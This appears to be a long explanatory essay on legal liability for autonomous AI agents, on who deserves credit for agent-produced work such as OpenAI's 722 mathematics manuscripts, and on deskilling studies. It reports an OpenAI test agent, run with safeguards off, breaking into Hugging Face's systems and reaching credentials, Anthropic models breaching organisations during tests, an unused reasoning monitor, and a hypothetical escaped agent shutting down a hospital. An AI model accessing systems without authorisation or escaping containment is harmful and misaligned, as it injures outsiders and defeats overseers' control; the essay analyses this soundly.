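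On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had reached internal datasets and login credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It had notified law enforcement but did not know whose system it was. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, and it made its first public statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

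OpenAI correctly describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed", but people at the company had chances to prevent them. One team noticed an agent reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious the problem was. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on this test. It later found that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The case is therefore closer to PocketOS than to the housing association, where everyone took reasonable care.

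### Why hacking law fits badly

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment that included a confession. But an employee could have intended to break in, whereas no one at OpenAI did. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

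In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), former department official Kiran Raj says that even if an agent acts intentionally, it will be hard to attribute that intention to the company. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) similarly summarizes a federal appeals court's ruling as holding that an AI agent can't violate hacking law, but its user might.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's briefing, that a prosecutor could rely on recklessness. One part of the Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. Testing a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks could be reckless. However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

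The two cited precedents have the same limit because both involved deliberate access, whereas OpenAI did not mean its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers at all. In 1988, Robert Morris released a program that spread across university, government and military computers. It caused more damage than he expected, but he had meant it to enter computers he had no right to use. Porsche damaged a car with a remote software update that it had sent on purpose.

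Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company whose agents hacked someone can plead ignorance, because after several incidents every developer knows what its agents may do. Developers can now foresee the general kind of harm but not a particular break-in, which raises the earlier dispute about the knowledge condition. General foresight may be enough for blame, but it is a weak basis for convicting someone of *intentional* access. FBI director Kash Patel has suggested that the bureau will concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude OpenAI.

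Hugging Face could bring a civil claim under the same Act, but it would have to show that someone violated the Act, so it would face the problem of intent again. British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the relevant British Act dates from 1990 and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm should be an offence.

### Whether existing liability is enough

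The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and leave no one liable. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he wants AI companies to answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

Suppose a developer contains its agents as well as anyone could reasonably demand, but one escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers. No one has committed a crime, because no person intended this, and a negligence claim fails because no one was careless. The rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs doesn't help either, because the employee must have committed a tort, or civil wrong, as the Institute for Law and AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. The hospital could still argue that the agent was a defective product, though such claims face difficulties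 when the product is software.

There is evidence that OpenAI was careless in the Hugging Face case, so the case doesn't prove Weil right. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, accepts that ordinary corporate liability can handle the case and thinks the gap in the law concerns agents that have no owner.

According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would make AI safer than new rules would. Bessent has told lawmakers he opposes giving AI companies the "liability exemption" he says they want. Weil shares much of this view. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* introduces him as arguing that liability may be the best tool for influencing developers' decisions. He disagrees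 with Bessent and Sacks mainly about whether current law imposes enough liability.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. There is also a good case for relying on the courts, since Ohm told senators that judges have adapted the same principles to new situations for centuries, and that state tort law and the FTC's powers could already reach AI companies.

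Lawsuits also depend on victims knowing whom to sue. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI told it. Cohen and colleagues report that when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, two of them had not noticed. *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not disclose two other incidents until outside researchers uncovered them, and that it probably had no legal duty to disclose them. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical" incidents, such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The White House's AI task force told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

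Even a victim who knows whom to sue may not want to. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, so a court may never decide how much care OpenAI owed it.

### A precaution that costs $1 million

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much care developers take and who bears the remaining losses. Suppose a developer's agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss to outsiders. Better containment would cost $1 million a year and reduce the chance to 1%. The expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, would fall from $2.5 million to $0.5 million a year, so the developer should spend the $1 million to prevent $2 million of expected harm.

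American courts often use this kind of comparison to decide whether someone was negligent. Under that approach, a developer would have to pay for a loss only if it had skipped the precaution. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if it had taken the precaution.

| Rule | Developer's expected yearly cost without the precaution | Developer's expected yearly cost with it | Expected loss left with victims if the developer takes it |
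| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | $2.5 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Strict liability | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | None |

Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to spend the $1 million. But the remaining $0.5 million in expected harm can affect whether it should run the agent at all. If the agent earns $1.2 million a year before these costs, the developer makes $200,000 under negligence law, while victims together lose an average of $500,000 a year. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $300,000 and would have to charge more, make the agent safer or withdraw it.

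Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court would never hear about. Suppose the developer's engineers know that another $200,000 of work would halve the remaining risk, saving victims $250,000 a year. The developer gains by doing the work under strict liability, but under a negligence rule it gains only if a victim could discover the missing precaution and convince a court that it was needed. Few precautions are well established for a new technology, yet an essay in Noema argues that developers are currently liable only if they neglect well-established precautions that claimants can prove would have prevented the harm.

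### Dogs and wolves

A proposal from Harvard takes medieval law about dogs and wolves as a model for AI agents. Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a wolf pays for any injury of the kind that wolves cause, however strong the cage was. The keeper of a dog pays only if they knew that this particular dog was dangerous, often because it had already bitten someone. Liability is therefore strict for dangerous kinds of animals and depends on the keeper's knowledge for others, and courts don't have to decide whether the animal is to blame.

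Kajunju's argument follows the rule that excuses a dog's owner only for the first bite, so a developer would be excused only for the first harm. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive quoted by Tucker, compares the models to a tiger whose owner left the cage unlocked. Leaving the cage unlocked is careless, but the owner of a wild animal would be liable even if the cage had been locked.

It is hard to decide which animal an agent resembles. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The same model could therefore count as a dog in one setting and a wolf in another, so a sensible rule would classify how a company uses a model and what access the company gives it. Under that rule, a repair-booking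 agent that can edit only a calendar would be a dog, while a model told to find security weaknesses with its safeguards off would be a wolf.

An incident with one AI model is also evidence about later models that the same company trains in a similar way, whereas one dog's bite is little evidence about the neighbour's dog. The law should therefore not excuse the first harm from each new release on the ground that the developer had no warning.

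### What the bills would change

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act through a bill called the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on 1 October. The terms described below come from a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A week after Graham's report, Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, described Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft House bill that would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue those developers.

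The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) and Bexis (2025), who writes for product liability lawyers, summarise it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against risks from advanced AI, has written a model bill for states.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What the other side must show | Harms covered | Status |
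| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers, who could also face criminal penalties | Operator: knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. Developer: lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Hacking | Senate bill, October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers that misuse or modify a system | Negligent design, negligent failure to warn, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Harm from AI products | Senate bill, 2025 |
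| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers of the most advanced models | That the model caused the harm; no need to prove negligence or a defect | Catastrophes | Model text for states, July 2026 |

On 2 December 2026, Rossini wrote in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remained, especially for model developers.

If the Hawley–Murphy bill had been law in July, OpenAI could not have argued that it didn't know its agents could hack, because it was measuring their hacking ability. The case would have depended on whether the sandbox and the monitoring were reasonable safeguards. The bill would therefore solve the problem of intent, but it would also allow criminal punishment of a developer that merely *should* have known, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. By Danaher's standard, which excludes punishment for ordinary negligence, the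 bill goes too far as a criminal law, though the same test would be normal in a civil claim.

The bill would not help the hospital in the earlier example, because the agent's developer had reasonable safeguards. The AI LEAD Act might, since an agent that breaks into hospitals sounds like a defective product, but the developer could reply that nobody knows how to build a capable agent without that risk. Bexis also notes that the Act has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, where a single copy departs from its intended design. That omission matters less for software than for drugs or cars, because copies of software are normally identical.

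The Future of Life Institute's bill would spare the hospital from proving a defect only if the harm was catastrophic. Trahan's draft is meant to make it easier for third parties such as the hospital to sue. It would close the gap that Weil describes only if it also covered developers that had taken reasonable care.

A different change would keep the rule on employers but give agents legal duties of their own. If an agent entered the hospital's computers, a court could then find that it had breached a duty and make the company pay, without asking whether the company was at fault. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* prefers this to treating the agent as if it were a human employee, which could lead courts to overlook important differences between people and AI systems. The agent would not need money or feelings to be given such duties. But someone would have to write duties for cases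 where human standards fit badly, such as how quickly a program that acts thousands of times an hour should detect its own mistake.

### When the developer cannot pay

All of these rules depend on the developer being able to pay. Suppose the developer in the $50 million example has only $10 million. If it skips the precaution, it has a 5% chance of losing $10 million, an expected cost of $500,000. Taking the precaution would cost $1 million under negligence. Under strict liability, it would cost $1 million plus a 1% chance of losing $10 million, an expected total of $1.1 million. Under either rule, the developer saves money by skipping the precaution, and if harm occurs, victims go without most of their compensation.

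Strict liability is slightly worse in this respect. Under negligence, the precaution is worth taking for a developer with more than $20 million, because it removes a 5% chance of having to pay. Under strict liability, it only cuts that chance from 5% to 1%, so it is worth taking only for a developer with more than $25 million. The largest AI companies have far more than this, but they could also cause far larger losses. In an extreme disaster, there might be no functioning court or no survivors to bring a claim.

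Compulsory insurance is one remedy. If the law required the developer to carry $50 million of cover, an insurer that set the premium at exactly the expected loss would charge $2.5 million a year without containment and $500,000 with it. The developer would save $2 million on its premium by spending $1 million on containment. Victims would also have an insurer to pay them.

Insurance gives AI developers a reason to be careful only if the insurer can check whether they have taken a precaution and knows how much it reduces the risk. If every developer paid the same premium, insurance would compensate victims but give developers no reason to be careful. Insurers have little experience of losses from escaped agents on which to base their prices. They can also run out of money. US law addresses this problem for nuclear power by requiring each plant operator to buy private insurance, making all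 operators contribute if one has an accident that exceeds its coverage, and capping total liability. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another, but victims would bear any loss above the cap.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Weil accepts that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms. He has proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss). Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would also allow them when a smaller accident reveals the risk of an accident too large for anyone to compensate.

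Suppose the weakness in the example also causes ten minor incidents, each costing $100,000, for every $50 million loss. A developer with $10 million leaves $40 million of each large loss unpaid. A court could recover that amount by adding $4 million to the damages for each of the ten minor incidents. The developer could then expect to pay about $2.55 million a year without the precaution and about $1.51 million with it, including the $1 million for containment. It would therefore have a reason to take the precaution before any large loss occurred.

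The method suits cases like Hugging Face, where the damage was limited but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But it would require courts to estimate how often minor incidents accompany a disaster that has never happened. The punitive award in the example is 40 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten times or more will rarely be constitutional. Developers would also have more reason to hide minor incidents, so the proposal would need a strong duty to report them.

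### Making agents legal persons

A legislature could instead make the agent a legal person, able to own money, buy insurance and be sued, as a company can. Victims could then sue the agent even if no human had done anything wrong, and they would not have to show that the agent was morally responsible.

Roman law had a related arrangement for enslaved people, who could trade with a fund that their master let them manage. If the master had ordered a transaction, he was liable for all of it. Otherwise, his liability could be limited to the value of the fund. This gave their trading partners some security but let the master decide how much he stood to lose.

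That limit is the main objection to legal personhood for agents. A developer could put $100,000 in an agent's account. If the agent then caused a $50 million loss, victims would collect only the $100,000, and the developer would argue that it owed nothing more because the agent was a separate legal person. The developer's expected yearly cost without the precaution would fall to $5,000, so it would have almost no reason to spend $1 million on safety. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, on product liability, rejects legal personhood for AI models. It also bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted on its own, as California's AB 316 already does.

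Legal personhood for AI agents would be safer for victims if the agent had to carry insurance for the full loss, or if its maker remained liable for whatever the agent couldn't pay. But then the insurance or the maker would protect victims, and the agent's legal status would add little.

The case for it is stronger when an agent has no owner, such as one still running on rented computers after its owner died. Lopez, founder of the AI Rights Institute, argues for a credit system for AI agents. A record of past conduct could help others decide whether to deal with an agent, but it would not pay anyone the agent had already harmed, and strangers whose computers it attacked could not have consulted the record first. Someone would still have to put up money to compensate victims before the agent started work.

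### Innovation and users' share of the fault

The most common objection to more liability is that it would slow useful innovation. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, answers a version of it from Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Frazier feared that liability rules that varied by state would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers. He also thought it was too early to rely on tort law because people had not yet agreed on what responsible AI development requires.

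That last point counts against negligence more than against strict liability, because only negligence requires a court to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, which is hard when the industry has no settled practice. The objection about cost is also partly mistaken. In the $50 million example, the remaining $500,000 of expected loss exists with or without strict liability, which moves it from victims to the company that profits from the agent.

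The objection is more convincing when an agent benefits people who don't pay for it. A developer that has to pay for every harm but receives only part of the benefit may withdraw an agent that does more good than harm. The housing association's agent made fewer mistakes than its staff. If the developer had to pay for every missed repair, while the association paid for staff mistakes only when someone was careless, the extra cost could lead the association to go back to using staff. A fair comparison would apply the same liability rule to the agent and the staff.

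Compulsory insurance could also hurt small developers, which would find it harder to afford a high premium or a specialist's inspection. The model bill on catastrophes avoids much of this problem by applying only to developers of the most advanced models. Some senators at the September hearing worried instead that new rules would help China overtake the United States, but losses that American hospitals or banks have to absorb also hurt the country.

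The other main objection is that users and deployers share the fault. Eastland notes that developers and users both influence how a model behaves. If developers paid for all the harm, a company like PocketOS would have less reason to keep powerful tokens away from its agents, while developers would have less reason to build safe agents if users paid for it all. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear the risk of errors they could not have foreseen.

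The AI LEAD Act would make deployers liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but let them ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and able to pay. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would let a victim collect full damages from any liable company, and each company's final share would depend on how much it contributed to the harm. The bill would also cancel contract terms that pass a leading developer's liability to other businesses.

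Suppose an agent causes a hospital to lose $1 million, and a court puts 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on a small deployer that has since gone bankrupt. The hospital would collect the full $1 million from the developer. The developer would pay more than its share, but otherwise the hospital would lose $300,000 even though it never chose to use the agent. PocketOS did choose to use an agent, so a court could reasonably reduce its compensation because it left the token where the agent could find it.

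## Who deserves credit when an agent succeeds

If the agent at PocketOS had succeeded, the person who set the task could hardly have claimed the repair as their own work. An *achievement gap* occurs when work produces something valuable but no person did enough to count as having achieved it. Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that automation creates such gaps, and that the gaps matter because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful.

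Lee Sedol won 18 world titles at the board game Go. In 2016 he lost a match 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind. He retired in 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one.

### Four conditions for an achievement

Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by four conditions:

1. **Value:** the result is worth something, or at least does no harm.
2. **Contribution:** the person played a significant part in producing it, and luck doesn't explain the result.
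3. **Cost:** the person put in effort, time, attention or some other sacrifice.
4. **Voluntariness:** the person chose to do it.

Lottery winners fail the second condition because, although they bought the ticket, luck made them rich. Some of the other conditions are less strict. Composing an opera was still an achievement for Mozart, even if it took him less effort than a lesser composer needed, and someone who ran a marathon at gunpoint would still have achieved something. Danaher and Nyholm therefore weigh all four conditions together.

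They argue that automation weakens the first three. Workers who maintain machines are like a band's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the performance. An Uber driver no longer has to look for customers or plan a route, so the work is less demanding. When a robot builds a car, the workers it displaced can no longer point to the car as something they made. Automation does little to change voluntariness, or how freely people choose their work.

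Supervisors keep more credit than other workers because they design the product and direct the machine that makes it. But they lose some of that credit if the machine finds its own methods. AlphaGo's strategies surprised the people who built it, and Danaher and Nyholm conclude that the designers were not responsible for its winning moves. The designers did achieve something more general by building a program that could beat Lee. Credit here resembles blame in Matthias's cases, where a developer could foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing any particular one.

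People deserve less credit for delegating a whole task to an agent than for supervising a machine. Danaher and Nyholm's supervisors write the plan and the machine carries it out, but an agent does both. Its user is more like a client who commissions a house, and who may deserve credit for a good brief or for spotting a flaw in the drawings. The user deserves less credit because their own ability explains very little of the result, not because the result is lucky. If an agent nearly always succeeds at a task, its success is no more lucky than a vending machine delivering the right drink.

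### Lost opportunities

In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Tigard (2021) agrees that automation threatens achievement but thinks talk of gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities. According to Scripter's (2024) summary of the objection in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, achievement gaps do not have the same structure as responsibility gaps.

The housing case shows why that is plausible. When the tenant went to hospital, her family wanted someone to answer for it. If the agent had cleared only real duplicates, nobody would have looked for someone to praise. Danaher and Nyholm describe workers who lose an opportunity, and that loss can be serious even if no praise is left unassigned. The two kinds of gap are more alike when an institution has to name someone, as it does for a prize, a promotion or the authorship of a paper.

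Scripter accepts the weak version of the thesis, that automation will remove some opportunities for achievement at work. Scripter's own objection is to the strong version, that automation will leave fewer opportunities overall. This requires the further premise that automation removes more opportunities than it creates, and Scripter finds no argument for that premise in Danaher and Nyholm's article.

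Suppose software takes over the diagnosis of skin cancer. A few specialists lose their advantage, but many less specialised doctors can now save patients they would have lost. Scripter calls this *achievement spread*, in which automating a smaller task helps less skilled people achieve the larger aim. In an *achievement swap*, automation frees people for other demanding work. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had freed economists from difficult calculations and let them concentrate on the concepts behind their models.

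Scripter considers the objection that easy successes are not achievements. If a company sold a device that let anyone cure any disease by touch, using it would achieve nothing. Scripter agrees, but replies that diagnosis is only one of a doctor's tasks and that the others remain hard. This reply works only for partial automation. End-to-end delegation leaves nothing hard within the task, so it is more like the healing device. The user could still replace the lost achievement by spending the time on something else difficult, provided agents don't soon take that over too. Scripter treats the overall balance as an unsettled empirical question.

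Some losses are of autonomy rather than achievement. Danaher and Nyholm mention Amazon warehouse workers who follow a route that an algorithm has planned. Scripter doubts that choosing a path between shelves was ever much of an achievement, and thinks the workers lose control over their own work, which he calls an *autonomy gap*. The distinction affects the remedy, because a manager who saw only an achievement gap might offer a prize for the fastest worker and leave the surveillance in place.

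### Why credit is harder to earn than blame

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues point out that people can deserve blame for a bad result merely by being careless, but deserve credit for a good one only if they put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice. Delegating a task removes much of the effort but not the duty to take care. A person who delegates can therefore deserve full blame for a bad result but hardly any credit for a good one.

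A consultant who asks an agent for a market report and sends it to a client unread is to blame for not checking the figures if the agent invented them. If the report is excellent, she has done nothing the client couldn't have done. She could earn credit by asking a question no one else had thought of, or by finding a subtle error in the agent's figures. But careful delegation does not earn much credit just because it avoids blame. The housing officer was not at fault when the agent merged the two repairs, and she would have deserved little praise if it had got everything right.

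The asymmetry causes practical problems with authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends four criteria: an author must contribute to the research, help draft the paper, approve the final version and be accountable for it. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, a language model can arguably meet the first two but not the last two. A person who submits the model's work unchanged can approve the paper and answer for it but has contributed almost nothing, so nobody meets all four criteria. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want authors to submit their prompts and the resulting text as an appendix, which would at least show who did what. They did this themselves after using ChatGPT to produce a document of initial ideas.

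### How people divide credit and blame

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 participants in 2023 to rate, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame a person deserved for a blog post. The participants were in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each read one story about Robin, who skims the post quickly before publishing it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post by hand with information from the internet, used a standard language model, or used a personalised model with extra training on Robin's own past writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation.

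The table shows the differences between average ratings, with Cohen's *d* in brackets. Cohen's *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Country | Credit: standard model compared with writing by hand | Blame: standard model compared with writing by hand | Credit: personalised model compared with standard model |
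| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | −18.5 (0.74) | +11.4 (0.67) | +14.3 (0.58) |
| United States | −24.7 (0.96) | +5.5 (0.33), not significant | +17.6 (0.68) |
| China | −11.8 (0.59) | −3.1 (0.20), not significant | +5.1 (0.26), not significant |
| Singapore | No usable data | No usable data | +17.6 (0.68) |

In all three countries with usable data, participants gave Robin less credit when Robin used a standard model. They did not blame Robin significantly less in any of these countries, and British participants blamed Robin more. Earp and colleagues note that this pattern could discourage people from using AI, or from admitting that they did. In Singapore, a programming error showed participants information about language models even when Robin wrote by hand, so the researchers discarded those ratings.

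Robin got about as much credit with the personalised model as for writing by hand, which Earp and colleagues think may partly address the achievement gap. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the personalised model's average was 4 to 7 points lower in all three countries and the difference in China only just missed statistical significance. There may be a small loss of credit that the study could not confirm.

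Participants also gave Robin more blame for harm than credit for benefit, even when Robin wrote by hand. Part of the asymmetry may therefore be unrelated to AI, although Earp and colleagues warn that ratings of credit and blame may not be directly comparable.

The experiment shows what people think Robin deserves, but they could all be wrong. Robin only skimmed the post in either case, but some participants explained the extra credit by saying that the personalised model drew on Robin's earlier work. This reason has some merit, since Danaher and Nyholm count a professional runner's years of training towards the achievement of finishing a marathon. But the runner uses that training during the race, while Robin didn't need any writing skill to get the post. Someone who thinks this difference matters could reject the extra credit.

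A study of driving seems to point the other way. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that warns of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. On a 200-point scale, participants rated an active assistant 86 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for one that happened (*d* = 1.64). They rated the driver's responsibility nearly the same for both outcomes. In Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, Bahrami suggests that people relax their standards when no harm occurs. A simpler explanation may be that a warning can help prevent a crash but doesn't cause one.

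The 86 points concern credit for a machine, so they do not contradict a claim about the people who use machines. The drivers' ratings lend that claim some support. Drivers with an active assistant were rated 43 points less responsible for avoiding a crash than drivers whose assistant was inactive, but only 28 points less responsible for having one.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the papers fall into 372 families of results. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

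New theorems are valuable, and whoever wrote the prompts presumably did so voluntarily. But typing out a problem takes little effort, and little mathematical ability if someone else posed it. The success of any one prompt was also partly luck, since only about one problem in eleven led to a published result. Luck mattered much less to getting a large number of successes from 4,000 problems. OpenAI as a company can therefore claim to have produced hundreds of results by more than chance, even if nobody there could have said in advance which problems would lead to them.

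The people who built the model have a better claim. Making a machine that solves open problems took great skill and effort, and it meets all four conditions for an achievement. But building it did not make its later results their own achievements, and the same is true of AlphaGo's designers. One person edited the write-up of a result about the Riemann zeta function for readability, and deserves credit for the writing but not for the proof.

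Other mathematicians posed the problems, proved the earlier theorems that the new proofs use, and wrote papers that models learn from. Mathematicians normally credit an earlier theorem's author by citing the theorem, and whoever builds on it gets credit for the new step. When an agent takes the new step, the credit for it doesn't pass back to the earlier author, who may never have thought about the problem.

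Citations leave out people whose writing helped train the model but whose theorems the proof doesn't use. Some of Earp and colleagues' participants gave Robin credit because the model had learned from Robin's work. By that reasoning, a great many mathematicians deserve a little credit for the 722 manuscripts, perhaps too little to measure, so the problem of many hands applies to credit as well as blame.

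Responsibility for the errors is easier to assign. OpenAI chose to publish the three withdrawn papers, even if none of its staff wrote the mistakes. Many of the manuscripts came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, and the company warned that some of the others might have problems. The warning makes OpenAI less blameworthy, but it also leaves some of the checking to other people.

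A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without anyone understanding it. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". If mathematicians earn credit for explaining such proofs, this could become one of Scripter's swaps, though it may not console a young researcher who needs new theorems to get a job. The advisers had also asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, which would help others judge how much any person contributed.

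### Authors who must explain their papers

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have tried to tie authorship to understanding. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that they did so because people can now use AI tools to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee fears talks by authors who cannot answer basic questions about their own work.

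Every submission to STOC 2027 needs a video of about 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. The conference's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with slides and editing, but a human author must give the talk and appear on screen. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers judge mainly the paper and don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

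STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires all authors to be human and to disclose any substantial use of AI, and it holds them fully responsible for what they submit. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announces similar terms for another computing conference, which had banned AI-written text the year before. These terms settle who answers for mistakes, but people can accept responsibility for a paper they don't understand, which the video is meant to prevent.

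An author who explains a difficult proof well deserves some credit, because that takes effort and skill. Credit for finding the proof is separate, since someone could get a proof from one prompt, study it for a fortnight and record an excellent talk. The rule is a better test of whether authors can answer for a proof than of whether they found it. A mathematician who has understood a proof can justify every step, whoever or whatever found it, whereas nobody at the housing association could give a reason for merging the two repairs.

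The video has weaknesses as a test of understanding. Only one of several authors has to appear, and that author could read out a script written by an agent. A recording also can't show whether the speaker could answer a question, which was one of the committee's main worries. A short live interview would be harder to fake. STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers, about twice the number submitted in each of the previous two years. Interviewing one author per paper for 25 minutes would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. The committee describes its rules as experiments, and it could try a less time-consuming one by holding interviews only for papers it hopes to accept. The recorded talk still gives authors a reason to study a proof that they might otherwise have submitted unread.

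## What people fail to learn when an agent does the task

A mathematician who submits an agent's proof unread may know no more about the problem than before. The same can happen in any job where an agent returns finished work. At the housing association, an officer who arranged repairs by hand for ten years and then gave the job to an agent may slowly forget how to do it, which is called *deskilling*. A colleague who joined after the agent took over never learned how. After a year of smooth bookings, either of them may wrongly conclude that they could arrange repairs without the agent.

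Researchers can detect a lost skill by testing the same people before and after they start to delegate, and a failure to learn by comparing beginners who had AI with beginners who did not. Most experiments so far have been on beginners, so researchers know more about skills people never acquire than about skills they lose.

### How doing a task teaches

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) begins with the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that learning "can only take place through the attempt to solve a problem". This describes much of what people learn at work, although "only" is too strong because people also learn from books. Suppose a programmer writes code to fetch customer records. She guesses what will happen if a record is missing, the program crashes, and the error message shows her that the guess was wrong. She keeps trying until the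 code works. A month later she needs the same technique and has to recall it, which strengthens her memory of it.

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do later and in other conditions. Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that one can improve without the other. Practice that feels harder because people have to recall things and correct their own errors often produces more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly.

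When a programmer hands a job to an agent, the agent makes the first attempt, receives the error message, corrects the code and returns a working program. She never made the wrong guess herself, so she doesn't find out that it was wrong, and next month she can ask the agent again instead of remembering the solution. She can still study the code and ask why it works, but the task doesn't require it. *Agentivism* (2026), a theory of learning with AI, holds that delegation can preserve learning if people continue to frame the problem, set the criteria and decide what counts as good evidence. Someone who delegates a whole task still frames the problem, but may accept the result without judging it.

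### Programmers learning a new library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio. Half could use a chatbot that saw their code and could write the full solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, they knew about the quiz beforehand.

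The programmers with the chatbot averaged 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those without it (*d* = 0.74), and they did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. This fits the idea that people learn from their mistakes, because the median programmer without the chatbot ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median programmer with it ran into only one.

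Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the chatbot users by how they had used it.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
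| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

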